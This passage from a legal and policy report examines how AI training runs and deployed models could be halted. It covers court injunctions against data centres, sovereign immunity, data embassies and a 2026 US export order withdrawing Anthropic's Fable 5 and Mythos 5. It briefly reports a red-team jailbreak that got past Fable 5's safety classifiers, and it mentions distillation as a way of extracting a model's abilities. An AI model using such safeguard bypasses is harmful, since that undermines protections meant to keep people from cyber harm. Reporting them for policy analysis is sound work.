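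The parent company may not need the local staff, however, if its engineers can control the machines remotely. Such control can extend a government's reach abroad. In 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a customer's emails, which Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft's staff could retrieve them from the United States, but the company refused, arguing that the warrant did not apply abroad. An appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data under their control wherever they store it, and the Supreme Court then dismissed the case as moot. The Act covers only handing over data, so the government would need a different legal power to have foreign machines shut down remotely, and the host country might see the shutdown as an intrusion.

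Cloud companies are also changing their systems to reassure foreign customers. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Amazon cloud for Europe that is isolated from the company's global infrastructure. If the isolation extends to the control systems, managers in Seattle may be unable to shut it down remotely. Microsoft lets some customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so that it cannot read their data. Microsoft could still cut the power, but it might be unable to find out whether a customer was training a banned model. An operator in that position could obey an order to close the whole site more easily than an order to stop one illegal job.

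In other arrangements, the American company does not run the site. Meinhardt and colleagues found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the building of "AI factories", its ready-made data centres for AI. Local telephone companies often run them. In those cases, an American court would have no American operator it could order to stop, although the government could still apply its rules on chips.

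The US government is trying to protect its access to data stored abroad. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *بياناتك ليست بعيدة عن يد واشنطن.. حتى لو مخزنة خارج أمريكا* (December 2026) reported a US diplomatic campaign against other governments' efforts to shield their data from US law. Meinhardt and colleagues argue that by promising to fight shutdown orders, cloud companies implicitly admit that they are still legally exposed to them.

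### State ownership and immunity

Sovereign immunity matters when a state puts its equipment in another country. It can protect the state from being sued, and it gives separate and usually stronger protection against the seizure of state property.

The main exception to state immunity is for commercial activity. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, a claimant can sue a foreign state over its business dealings. Seizing the state's property to satisfy a judgment is harder, and generally requires the state to be using that property for commercial activity in the United States. The International Court of Justice applied a similar distinction in 2012. Greek claimants with a judgment against Germany over a Nazi massacre had registered a legal charge on Villa Vigoni, a German-owned cultural centre in Italy. The court held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing the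 charge, because Germany was using the villa for a governmental purpose and had not consented to the charge.

A court might have trouble applying that distinction to a data centre. A foreign government that rented its chips to customers would probably be engaging in commerce, while one that trained models for its army would not. The same building could be used for both, perhaps in the same week, and the court might need the operator's records to decide whether it could seize anything.

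State-owned companies usually have less protection than the state itself. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that the 1976 Act did not protect Halkbank, a bank majority-owned by the Turkish state, from criminal prosecution, but it left open whether older rules of immunity might protect it. A state can also own a project without running it. The Abu Dhabi government sponsors a $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud" with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, but CNAS lists the American company Oracle as its operator. Immunity might block a seizure there but leave the US government free to give orders to Oracle.

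### Data embassies

A host state can also agree in advance not to enter a foreign government's data centre, which is then known as a data embassy. Estonia created the first data embassy, in Luxembourg, to back up essential government records in case of invasion or cyberattack. According to Daniel Nieto of the research company Gartner, an ordinary foreign backup remains subject to the host's courts and warrants, but a treaty can give servers protection like that of a physical embassy (Allan, 2026, *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion*).

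Estonia and Luxembourg signed their agreement in June 2017, and its text appears in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy“* (2017), the bill by which Luxembourg's parliament approved it. No Luxembourg official, judge or police officer may enter the premises housing Estonia's equipment without Estonia's approval. The premises are exempt from search and seizure, and the equipment is immune "from every form of legal process". Either government must give 24 months' notice to end the agreement, and Luxembourg must then return the equipment to Estonia.

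The agreement has limits that would matter under an AI ban. Luxembourg may presume that Estonia consents to entry during a fire or other emergency that needs immediate protective measures. A government might argue that a dangerous training run was such an emergency, although the drafters were probably thinking of physical accidents. The premises must also be used only for the agreed purpose of hosting Estonian data and information systems. If Estonia used them to train a banned model, Luxembourg could take the dispute to arbitration, but appointing the arbitrators alone could take three months, far longer than a banned run at an example site. The agreement also gives individuals no immunity, so Luxembourg could still prosecute a technician for breaking its laws.

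Monaco set up a data embassy in Luxembourg in 2021, according to Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*, and several Gulf states now want to host such embassies. The legal protection offered varies considerably.

Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission, 2018) covers foreign companies as well as governments. It gives the courts of a customer's home country exclusive jurisdiction over the customer's content if Bahrain has approved both the country and the data centre. Content includes software and the results of computations, which would presumably cover the weights of a trained model. But the law does not mention immunity for buildings or hardware. Bahrain might therefore be able to switch off the machines but have no authority to order the model on them deleted.

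Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 would go further. Foreign governments could have "private hubs" with immunities for their premises, staff, data and technology, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. "Virtual hubs" would serve other foreign customers, and courts in the customer's country could issue binding orders about the content. Saudi authorities could still intervene to protect the kingdom's vital interests, according to Bird & Bird's *KSA*. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists the law as an unenacted draft. The United Arab Emirates and India are at an earlier stage. In January 2026 their leaders told officials to explore "Digital Embassies" between the two countries, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement*.

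Estonia's site stores records and runs government services, and nothing suggests that anyone has used a data embassy to train a large AI model. The Saudi proposal is more worrying because it explicitly aims to attract advanced technology. A treaty banning dangerous AI would have to override these immunities, or at least give inspectors a right of entry that both the host and the foreign government accept.

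### The links at the four example sites

We assume that the first two sites use American chips, as the third does. The table leaves out claims based on effects at home, since any state could make one about any of the sites.

| Site | States with a link | Who could receive the order | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. US company in the US | US: location, operator and chips | The operator's managers | Finding a legal power that covers the case |
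| 2. US company in Malaysia | Malaysia: location; US: operator and chips | Managers in Malaysia or the parent company in the US | The Malaysian subsidiary might refuse the parent's instructions |
| 3. Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Malaysia: location; China: ownership; US: chips | Managers in Malaysia or the parent company in China | The US can reach the chip suppliers but not the operator |
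| 4. Chinese state in China | China: location and operator; US: chips, if American | Chinese officials | The same state owns the site and controls the police |

At the second site, Washington could act without Malaysia's help if the parent company could shut down the machines remotely. At the third, it would need help from either Malaysia or China. If China helped to enforce a ban, as MIRI proposes, Beijing could order the parent company's managers in China to stop the run, so the third site could be easier to close than it first appears.

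The fourth site would remain out of reach of foreign courts even if all its chips were American. If China moved the same equipment to Malaysia, Malaysian police could enter, subject to China's immunity. But if Malaysia had first signed an agreement like Luxembourg's, its police would need China's permission to enter.

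## Getting a shutdown order from a domestic court

The first example site, which a US company runs in the United States, is the easiest to close through the courts because no other country has to agree. Even there, someone has to find a law the operator is breaking and persuade a judge to act before the training run ends.

### A claim and the right to bring it

No American statute prohibits large training runs, so opponents of data centres have relied on other laws. Batt (2026), in *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom*, describes a wave of suits claiming that a project lacked a permit or that officials approved it without properly studying its effects. In one of the earliest, from 2020, a Chilean court required further environmental review of a Google data centre in a region short of water.

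The plaintiff also needs standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute. In a US federal court, this requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a court order would probably remedy. An organisation can sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, used this rule when it sued the AI company xAI over the gas turbines that power its Colossus 2 data centre. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) names six members who spend their daily lives in the surrounding neighbourhoods, some of whom live less than a mile from the turbines.

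The NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce its rules in court, normally after giving 60 days' notice. A law against dangerous AI training could include a similar right, but it would need a much shorter notice period because an example site could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days.

### Emergency orders and the Pine Island case

Because a lawsuit can take years, plaintiffs often ask for a temporary order to prevent harm in the meantime. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order before the defendant can respond, but the order then lasts only 14 days unless the judge extends it. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the other side, usually with a hearing, and can last until the end of the trial. To get one, the plaintiff must show that it will probably win the case and that, without the order, it will probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm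 that money could not make up for later. It must also show that the balance of hardship is in its favour and that the order is in the public interest.

State courts apply their own tests, and Minnesota's helped to halt a Google data centre in May 2026. The developer, Ryan Companies, planned the $1 billion project for a 482-acre site in Pine Island, a town of about 3,700 people, according to Engineering News-Record's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*. At least 100 of those acres were for data centres. A local non-profit, the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy (MCEA), sued in October 2025 over the city's environmental review. Judge Patrick Biren refused its first request for a restraining order in December because construction was unlikely to start before July.

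By the next hearing, in April, the city had issued a permit and July was much closer. Biren granted the order on 22 May. Goodhue County District Court's *Order and Memorandum Granting Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) explains that a plaintiff must first show irreparable harm. The judge then weighs five factors: the parties' past relationship, the harm to each side, the plaintiff's chance of winning, public policy, and the work of supervising the order. Biren considered the first neutral and the other four favourable to MCEA. Construction would make MCEA's challenge to the review pointless, while Ryan expected a delay to cost it at least $5 million.

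Minnesota judges can grant a temporary order even when the plaintiff's chances are doubtful, so MCEA did not have to show that it would probably win. MCEA had obtained documents in which Ryan told the city that the project was for a single large company, although the published review described the project only in general terms. This suggested the city should have used a stricter procedure.

Ryan objected that the judge would have to become a construction overseer. Biren dismissed this as hyperbole, because there would be no construction to oversee. An order to stop a training run would be harder to supervise, because the judge would need an expert to check whether the run was still going, whereas anyone can see whether builders are working.

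A plaintiff usually has to provide security, which is money to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. Ryan wanted $5 million, but Biren set the minimum of $2,000, partly because the city had not properly answered MCEA's request for documents. Federal judges can also choose the amount, and the US government does not have to provide security. For a working data centre, the sum could be far more than a charity can afford. An example site renting out H100s for $2 an hour each would lose $2.4 million a day, or about $34 million during a 14-day order.

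The Pine Island case ended in a settlement, which the city council approved on 28 October. MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026) reports that a state agency will supervise a new assessment, and that nobody can build until the agency and the city approve a plan to limit the project's effects. The city's earlier approvals remain valid, so Google may still build the data centre. MCEA had obtained the order seven months after filing suit, which was soon enough only because construction had not begun.

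### Permanent orders, appeals and contempt

A plaintiff who wins at trial in a federal court must still meet a separate test to get a permanent injunction. The Supreme Court set out this test in 2006 in a patent dispute involving eBay. The plaintiff must show that its injury is irreparable and that damages would be inadequate. The judge also considers the hardship to each side and the public interest.

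Congress can limit a court's discretion over whether to order a shutdown. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly complete Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish, the snail darter, even though the government had already spent over $100 million on the project. The judges held that the Endangered Species Act did not let them weigh the cost. Congress exempted the dam in 1979, and its builders finished it. An AI ban could be equally strict, but a later Congress could also make exceptions.

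A defendant can appeal against a federal injunction immediately, but the order remains in force during the appeal unless a judge suspends it by granting a stay. Appeals judges might grant a stay of a few days just to read the papers, and an example site could finish a run to 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

If the company disobeys, the judge can hold it in civil contempt and fine it for every day or hour it continues. The judge can also jail managers until they comply. Criminal contempt punishes disobedience that has already happened, but requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and, for serious penalties, a jury. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned $52 million in fines against a mineworkers' union because the union had not had a jury trial. A developer that had already completed a banned run could also demand a jury trial, so a judge would do better to announce hourly fines in advance. Federal injunctions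 also bind a company's staff and anyone who knowingly helps them, so an engineer who restarted the job could go to prison.

German courts enforce injunctions through penalties with fixed limits instead of contempt. For each violation, a judge can fine the company up to €250,000 or detain its managers for up to six months. Such a fine might not worry the owner of a site with $1.6 billion of chips unless the judge imposed it often. Plaintiffs also risk more under German law. Anyone who enforces an emergency order that was unjustified from the start must compensate the defendant for the resulting loss, whereas an American plaintiff usually risks only the security they posted.

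### The turbines that power Colossus 2

The suit against xAI concerns a data centre that is already operating. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company it needed no permits for turbines in Southaven, just across the state border from Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. The regulator considered the turbines mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year. By December xAI had 27 turbines totalling at least 495 megawatts, enough for almost ten example sites. It had 57 by June 2026, according to court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

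The NAACP sued in April 2026, and in May it asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and pollution controls. On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She rejected the claim that the turbines were mobile and said the state regulator's opinion did not bind her (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The NAACP is also seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

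The US Justice Department took xAI's side and tried to end the suit. On 19 October the court ruled that the government could join the case but could not dismiss it on its own, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from one of the groups representing the NAACP. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that four days later the department asked the court to declare that the suit could not continue over its objection. If higher courts agree with the October ruling, private groups could enforce an AI ban that allowed such suits, even if the president opposed it.

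xAI argues that an injunction would make its chatbot Grok "effectively cease to function" and cost billions of dollars. It also says the US military uses Grok to select targets in an ongoing conflict. The Defense Department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, warned that without the turbines xAI would lose capacity to train future versions of Grok, according to Utility Dive. An injunction could therefore interrupt training, although the NAACP's complaint is about the air.

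Any AI developer with military customers could oppose a shutdown order by arguing that the military's need for its systems outweighs the possible harm, and this argument could be effective. The federal test for preliminary injunctions comes from *Winter*, a 2008 Supreme Court case. Environmental groups had won limits on the US Navy's use of sonar in order to protect whales. The Court lifted the disputed limits because the Navy's need for realistic exercises outweighed the possible harm.

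The court postponed the injunction hearing planned for 24 August, and the case updates in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* list no decision on the request through 30 October. xAI has agreed to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027, according to Webull, and is building a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with a permit. If the dispute lasts much longer, the unpermitted turbines may be gone before the court rules.

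### What judges have stopped, and why

Other plaintiffs have used environmental and planning law successfully. In California, Judge Brooks Anderholt overturned Imperial County's approval of a 330-megawatt data centre of nearly a million square feet (Suzuki, 2026, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*). The county had let the developer combine several plots of land without first studying the environmental effects of the whole project. Dodd (2026, *Judge rules data center project must undergo full environmental review*) reported the ruling on 1 September, but other outlets date it to 9 September. The developer, Sebastian Rucci, plans to ask for a new trial and then appeal, and is considering other locations (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review*).

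In Nevada, Boulder City and the Center for Biological Diversity challenged the federal Bureau of Land Management's approval of the Townsite Data Center, a project on public land. The Bureau had relied on an old environmental study of a solar plant. Goodlede's *Federal judge halts data center construction on public land* summarises a report of 1 September that a tribunal had suspended the approval until it could hear the full case. Although the headline says "federal judge", the tribunal is part of the Interior Department, which also runs the Bureau, and the Interior Secretary can overrule it. The Bureau had until 21 September to respond.

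A Massachusetts judge temporarily blocked the expansion of a data centre in Lowell because opponents may not have had a full opportunity to be heard, according to Law360's *Mass. Data Center's Expansion Paused For Now*. A lawsuit can also have an effect without a ruling. After the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy (MCEA) sued, the city of Hermantown decided to update its review of a Google project that would need at least 700 megawatts, according to the group's *Legal updates on MCEA's data center cases*.

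Judges sometimes reject challenges to data centres. On 6 November an Illinois judge dismissed a suit over a data centre in Sangamon County, noting that the county board had authority over zoning, public health and building safety (Raju, 2026, *Judge dismisses county's first data center lawsuit*).

These cases suggest that courts will stop construction, permits or perhaps a power supply when somebody has skipped a required procedure. None of the judges ruled that training an AI model was too dangerous. But the plaintiffs had not asked them to, so the cases reveal little about how a judge would respond to that argument.

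Developers have started to challenge local bans in court. Hill County, the first county in Texas to ban new data centres for a year, withdrew its ban a week after a developer sued, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. The developer argued that the county had no power to impose the ban. In Hawkins, Tennessee, a cryptocurrency mining company claims that a ban violates its constitutional rights to due process and equal protection. Imperial County is also in a legal dispute with Rucci's company over a moratorium.

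Congress has much broader powers than a county, so a national ban would be harder to challenge on the Texas developer's grounds. Owners might instead demand compensation for the lost use of their property. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. A permanent ban on using expensive chips for training could be more difficult for the government to defend, although the owners could still use them for other work.

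### Orders about the models themselves

Court orders have occasionally covered algorithms as well as buildings and permits. In 2022 a US federal court approved a settlement in a children's privacy case that required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms it had developed with data collected illegally from children.

Music publishers led by Concord asked a California court to stop the AI company Anthropic from using their song lyrics to train future models. Judge Eumi Lee refused on 25 March 2025, as Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* explains. The publishers had not said how many songs the order would cover, and the number seemed to keep growing. They also had not given Anthropic a reliable way to identify the lyrics it had to avoid. Lee added that they had not proved irreparable harm, since money might compensate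 them for any lost sales.

The publishers continued to seek damages. In January 2026 they filed a second suit for over $3 billion, accusing Anthropic of obtaining more than 20,000 songs from pirate sources. Anthropic had also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a separate case with authors, and in June a judge was still considering whether that settlement was fair, according to Batt.

A German group avoided the problem of vagueness by suing over nine songs. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and ordered the company to stop reproducing them in its models and their answers. The judgment was open to appeal. The case is probably the nearest thing to a counterexample, because the court treated the contents of a trained model as illegal. But the ruling was based on copyright, and OpenAI could comply without stopping training.

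### What a clear order against a training run would say

A judge enforcing a numerical ceiling would still have to deal with subsidiaries, saved copies and runs split between sites. An order enforcing MIRI's ceiling at the first example site might contain the following terms.

| Part of the order | Possible wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People bound | The operator, its parent company, their staff and anyone who knowingly helps them | A contractor could otherwise continue the run |
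| Forbidden act | Any computation that changes the weights of a new model after its total reaches 10²⁴ FLOP | "Dangerous training" would be too vague |
| Method of counting | Include earlier stages and work at other sites, converted to 16-bit operations where necessary | The developer could otherwise divide the run |
| Deadline | Stop within one hour of receiving the order | "Promptly" could allow the run to finish |
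| Saved weights | Give one sealed copy to a court-appointed expert and do not use, copy or move any others | The developer could otherwise resume elsewhere |
| Proof | Keep all logs, admit the expert and file a sworn report within 24 hours | The judge cannot see whether the job has stopped |
| Permitted work | Continue running existing models for customers | This reduces the harm to other people |

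The forbidden act is precisely defined, but while the chips were still running, the operator and the expert might disagree about the total compute used. An emergency order would be safer if it stopped all training at the site until the operator proved that it was below the ceiling. That would interrupt some lawful work, so the judge would probably want a hearing within days.

### Suing over catastrophic risk

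Without a ban, a private plaintiff would have to convince the judge that the training run itself was an unacceptable danger. One possible claim is nuisance, which covers activities that interfere with other people's property or the public's safety. Judges can stop a nuisance before it causes harm, but they usually want strong evidence that the harm will happen.

The plaintiff's best argument is that nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe. In 2007 the Supreme Court allowed Massachusetts to sue the US government over climate change, reasoning that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real". A plaintiff could also cite the industry's own warnings. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

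American courts have also stopped a scientific experiment because nobody had studied its risks properly. In 1984 Judge John Sirica blocked a University of California plan to spray genetically modified bacteria on potato plants to protect them from frost, and an appeals court agreed the next year. The judges found that the National Institutes of Health had approved the test without adequately considering whether the bacteria might spread. They did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. Researchers eventually carried out the test in 1987.

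However, that case depended on a federal agency's decision, and a company training a model with its own money may not need federal approval. Even where an agency is involved, its environmental review is harder to challenge since the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer more to such reviews.

The best argument against the plaintiff is that the danger is too speculative for a court to act on. In 2008 two men asked a court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. They lost, and an appeals court ruled in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing. It added that the US government did not control the collider. Also in 2010, Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint because the claimant had not coherently explained how the disaster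 would happen.

AI plaintiffs would have better evidence than the collider plaintiffs did, since many AI researchers take the danger seriously, whereas CERN, which built the collider, had published safety reviews finding no threat. That might be enough for standing, but to get a preliminary injunction they would also have to show that irreparable harm is likely. In *Winter* the Supreme Court rejected a lower court's view that a possibility was enough. Even a plaintiff who persuaded the judge that a run had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe might therefore lose. The developer could also argue that stopping one run would achieve little if its competitors carried on.

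Under current law, the developer would probably win. A government would have a better chance of getting an order, especially if a statute supported its case. In 1979 the US government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act allowed injunctions to protect nuclear secrets, and the judge feared that a mistake could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case six months later, after other people had published similar information.

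A private plaintiff would have a much better chance of winning if Congress set a fixed limit on training compute, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and let citizens enforce it. The plaintiff would then only have to prove that a training run exceeded the limit, and could leave it to Congress to judge whether such runs might destroy humanity.

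## Shutting down a system by government order

Government orders can work much faster than lawsuits. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department restricting its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By the end of the day, Anthropic had withdrawn both models from all customers worldwide. If an example site had started a training run when the letter arrived, the run would have reached less than half of MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by midnight.

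### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the company gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. It offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a "jailbreak", a way around these safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

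Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any "foreign person" access to it, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under American export law, a wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

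Under the export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore applied to foreign students in California and to Anthropic's foreign engineers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it also shut out Americans, which the letter did not require. Its other models stayed available. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access while evaluating the two systems, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

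### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. The fullest early account from the government's side came from David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon usable (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Bove (2026) also cites a report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily (*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

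Anthropic thought the danger was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws found this way were simple and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic later tested this claim on several older and weaker models. In one case in the Amazon report, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all the models tested could do the same.

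Anthropic published more evidence than the government did, but it had a strong commercial interest in the result. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the matter was so urgent. Officials might still have thought it safer to cut off access first and test afterwards, since a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could have given the public the abilities of Mythos 5.

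Some observers suspected another motive. The Defense Department had blacklisted Anthropic in February after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order as proof he had been right. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

### How Anthropic got its models back

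Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for some users of Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption covered a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Bove, the partners were over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Fable 5 remained unavailable and that Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the requirements again.

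On the same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI described this as a short-term step taken at the government's request.

Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In its own, more specific list of commitments, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and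 computing power for joint research. It had already trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

No statute required Anthropic to make these promises. An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary process for showing new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part. The threat of another letter gives officials a lot of influence over developers in the United States. The threat also lets them bargain, and a ban would be weak if a minister could lift it in return for promises of cooperation.

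### The legal basis for the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company. A general rule would normally take much longer because the department would publish a proposal and invite comments. BIS had often used "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters were often a first step towards public restrictions. The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it applied to every foreign person in the world.

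The process inside the government is also short. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said BIS did not need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter, and no other agency reviewed the letter in this case.

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including through interim controls such as informing a person that a licence is required. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

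Neither provision fits the letter well. On the first, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asked whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that, in their reading, the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. The second provision concerns a short list of countries, whereas the letter applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Chinese spy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), however, says the models' reported ability to carry out cyberattacks gives the finding of risk some factual basis,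 though it calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export controls apply when someone sends a controlled item abroad or releases controlled technology to a foreigner. A customer of Fable 5 sends questions over the internet to a server that holds the model's weights, and receives only the answers. If this service is not an export, the Commerce Department had no authority to require a licence for it.

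The department's past statements support that objection. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on ever since. In them, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export controls as long as the user did not receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. The bill would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power. It was still pending at the end of June.

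For foreigners inside the United States, the department would have to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to them as an export to their home country. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that using a chatbot does not fit this rule either. BIS explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release, because the technology stays hidden.

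The Commerce Department could reply in two ways. First, it could argue that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. By analogy, ordinary use of a model should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

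Rozenshtein suggests the other reply, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it explained how to build a tool for cyberattacks. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This argument seems stronger, but it would justify blocking dangerous answers more easily than withdrawing a whole model. Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular answers.

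The law is clearer when the weights move. If an American company sent a model's weights to its data centre in Malaysia, it would be exporting them in the ordinary sense. An "is informed" letter might therefore stop the company from moving a half-finished training run to the second example site. Training a model at the first site involves no export, so a letter could only hinder it by keeping foreign engineers away from the weights.

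### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

No court has decided whether the order was legal. Anthropic did not challenge it, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, uses Anthropic's models to make software for lawyers, and some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime.

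Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The controls ended a week later. Legion then dropped the case, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

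Even if the case had continued, Legion would have faced an unusual obstacle, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. People who challenge a federal agency normally rely on that Act, which lets judges overturn decisions that are arbitrary or badly reasoned. Without it, a plaintiff has to show that the department exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it made a poor decision.

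### What the order left running

The June order cut off access to finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. The company kept its chips, its data centres and the weights of both models, and it used the 18 days to train the new classifier. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the order as part of a shift among policymakers from controlling the technology itself to controlling who may use it. A ban on development would instead have to prevent the model from being built.

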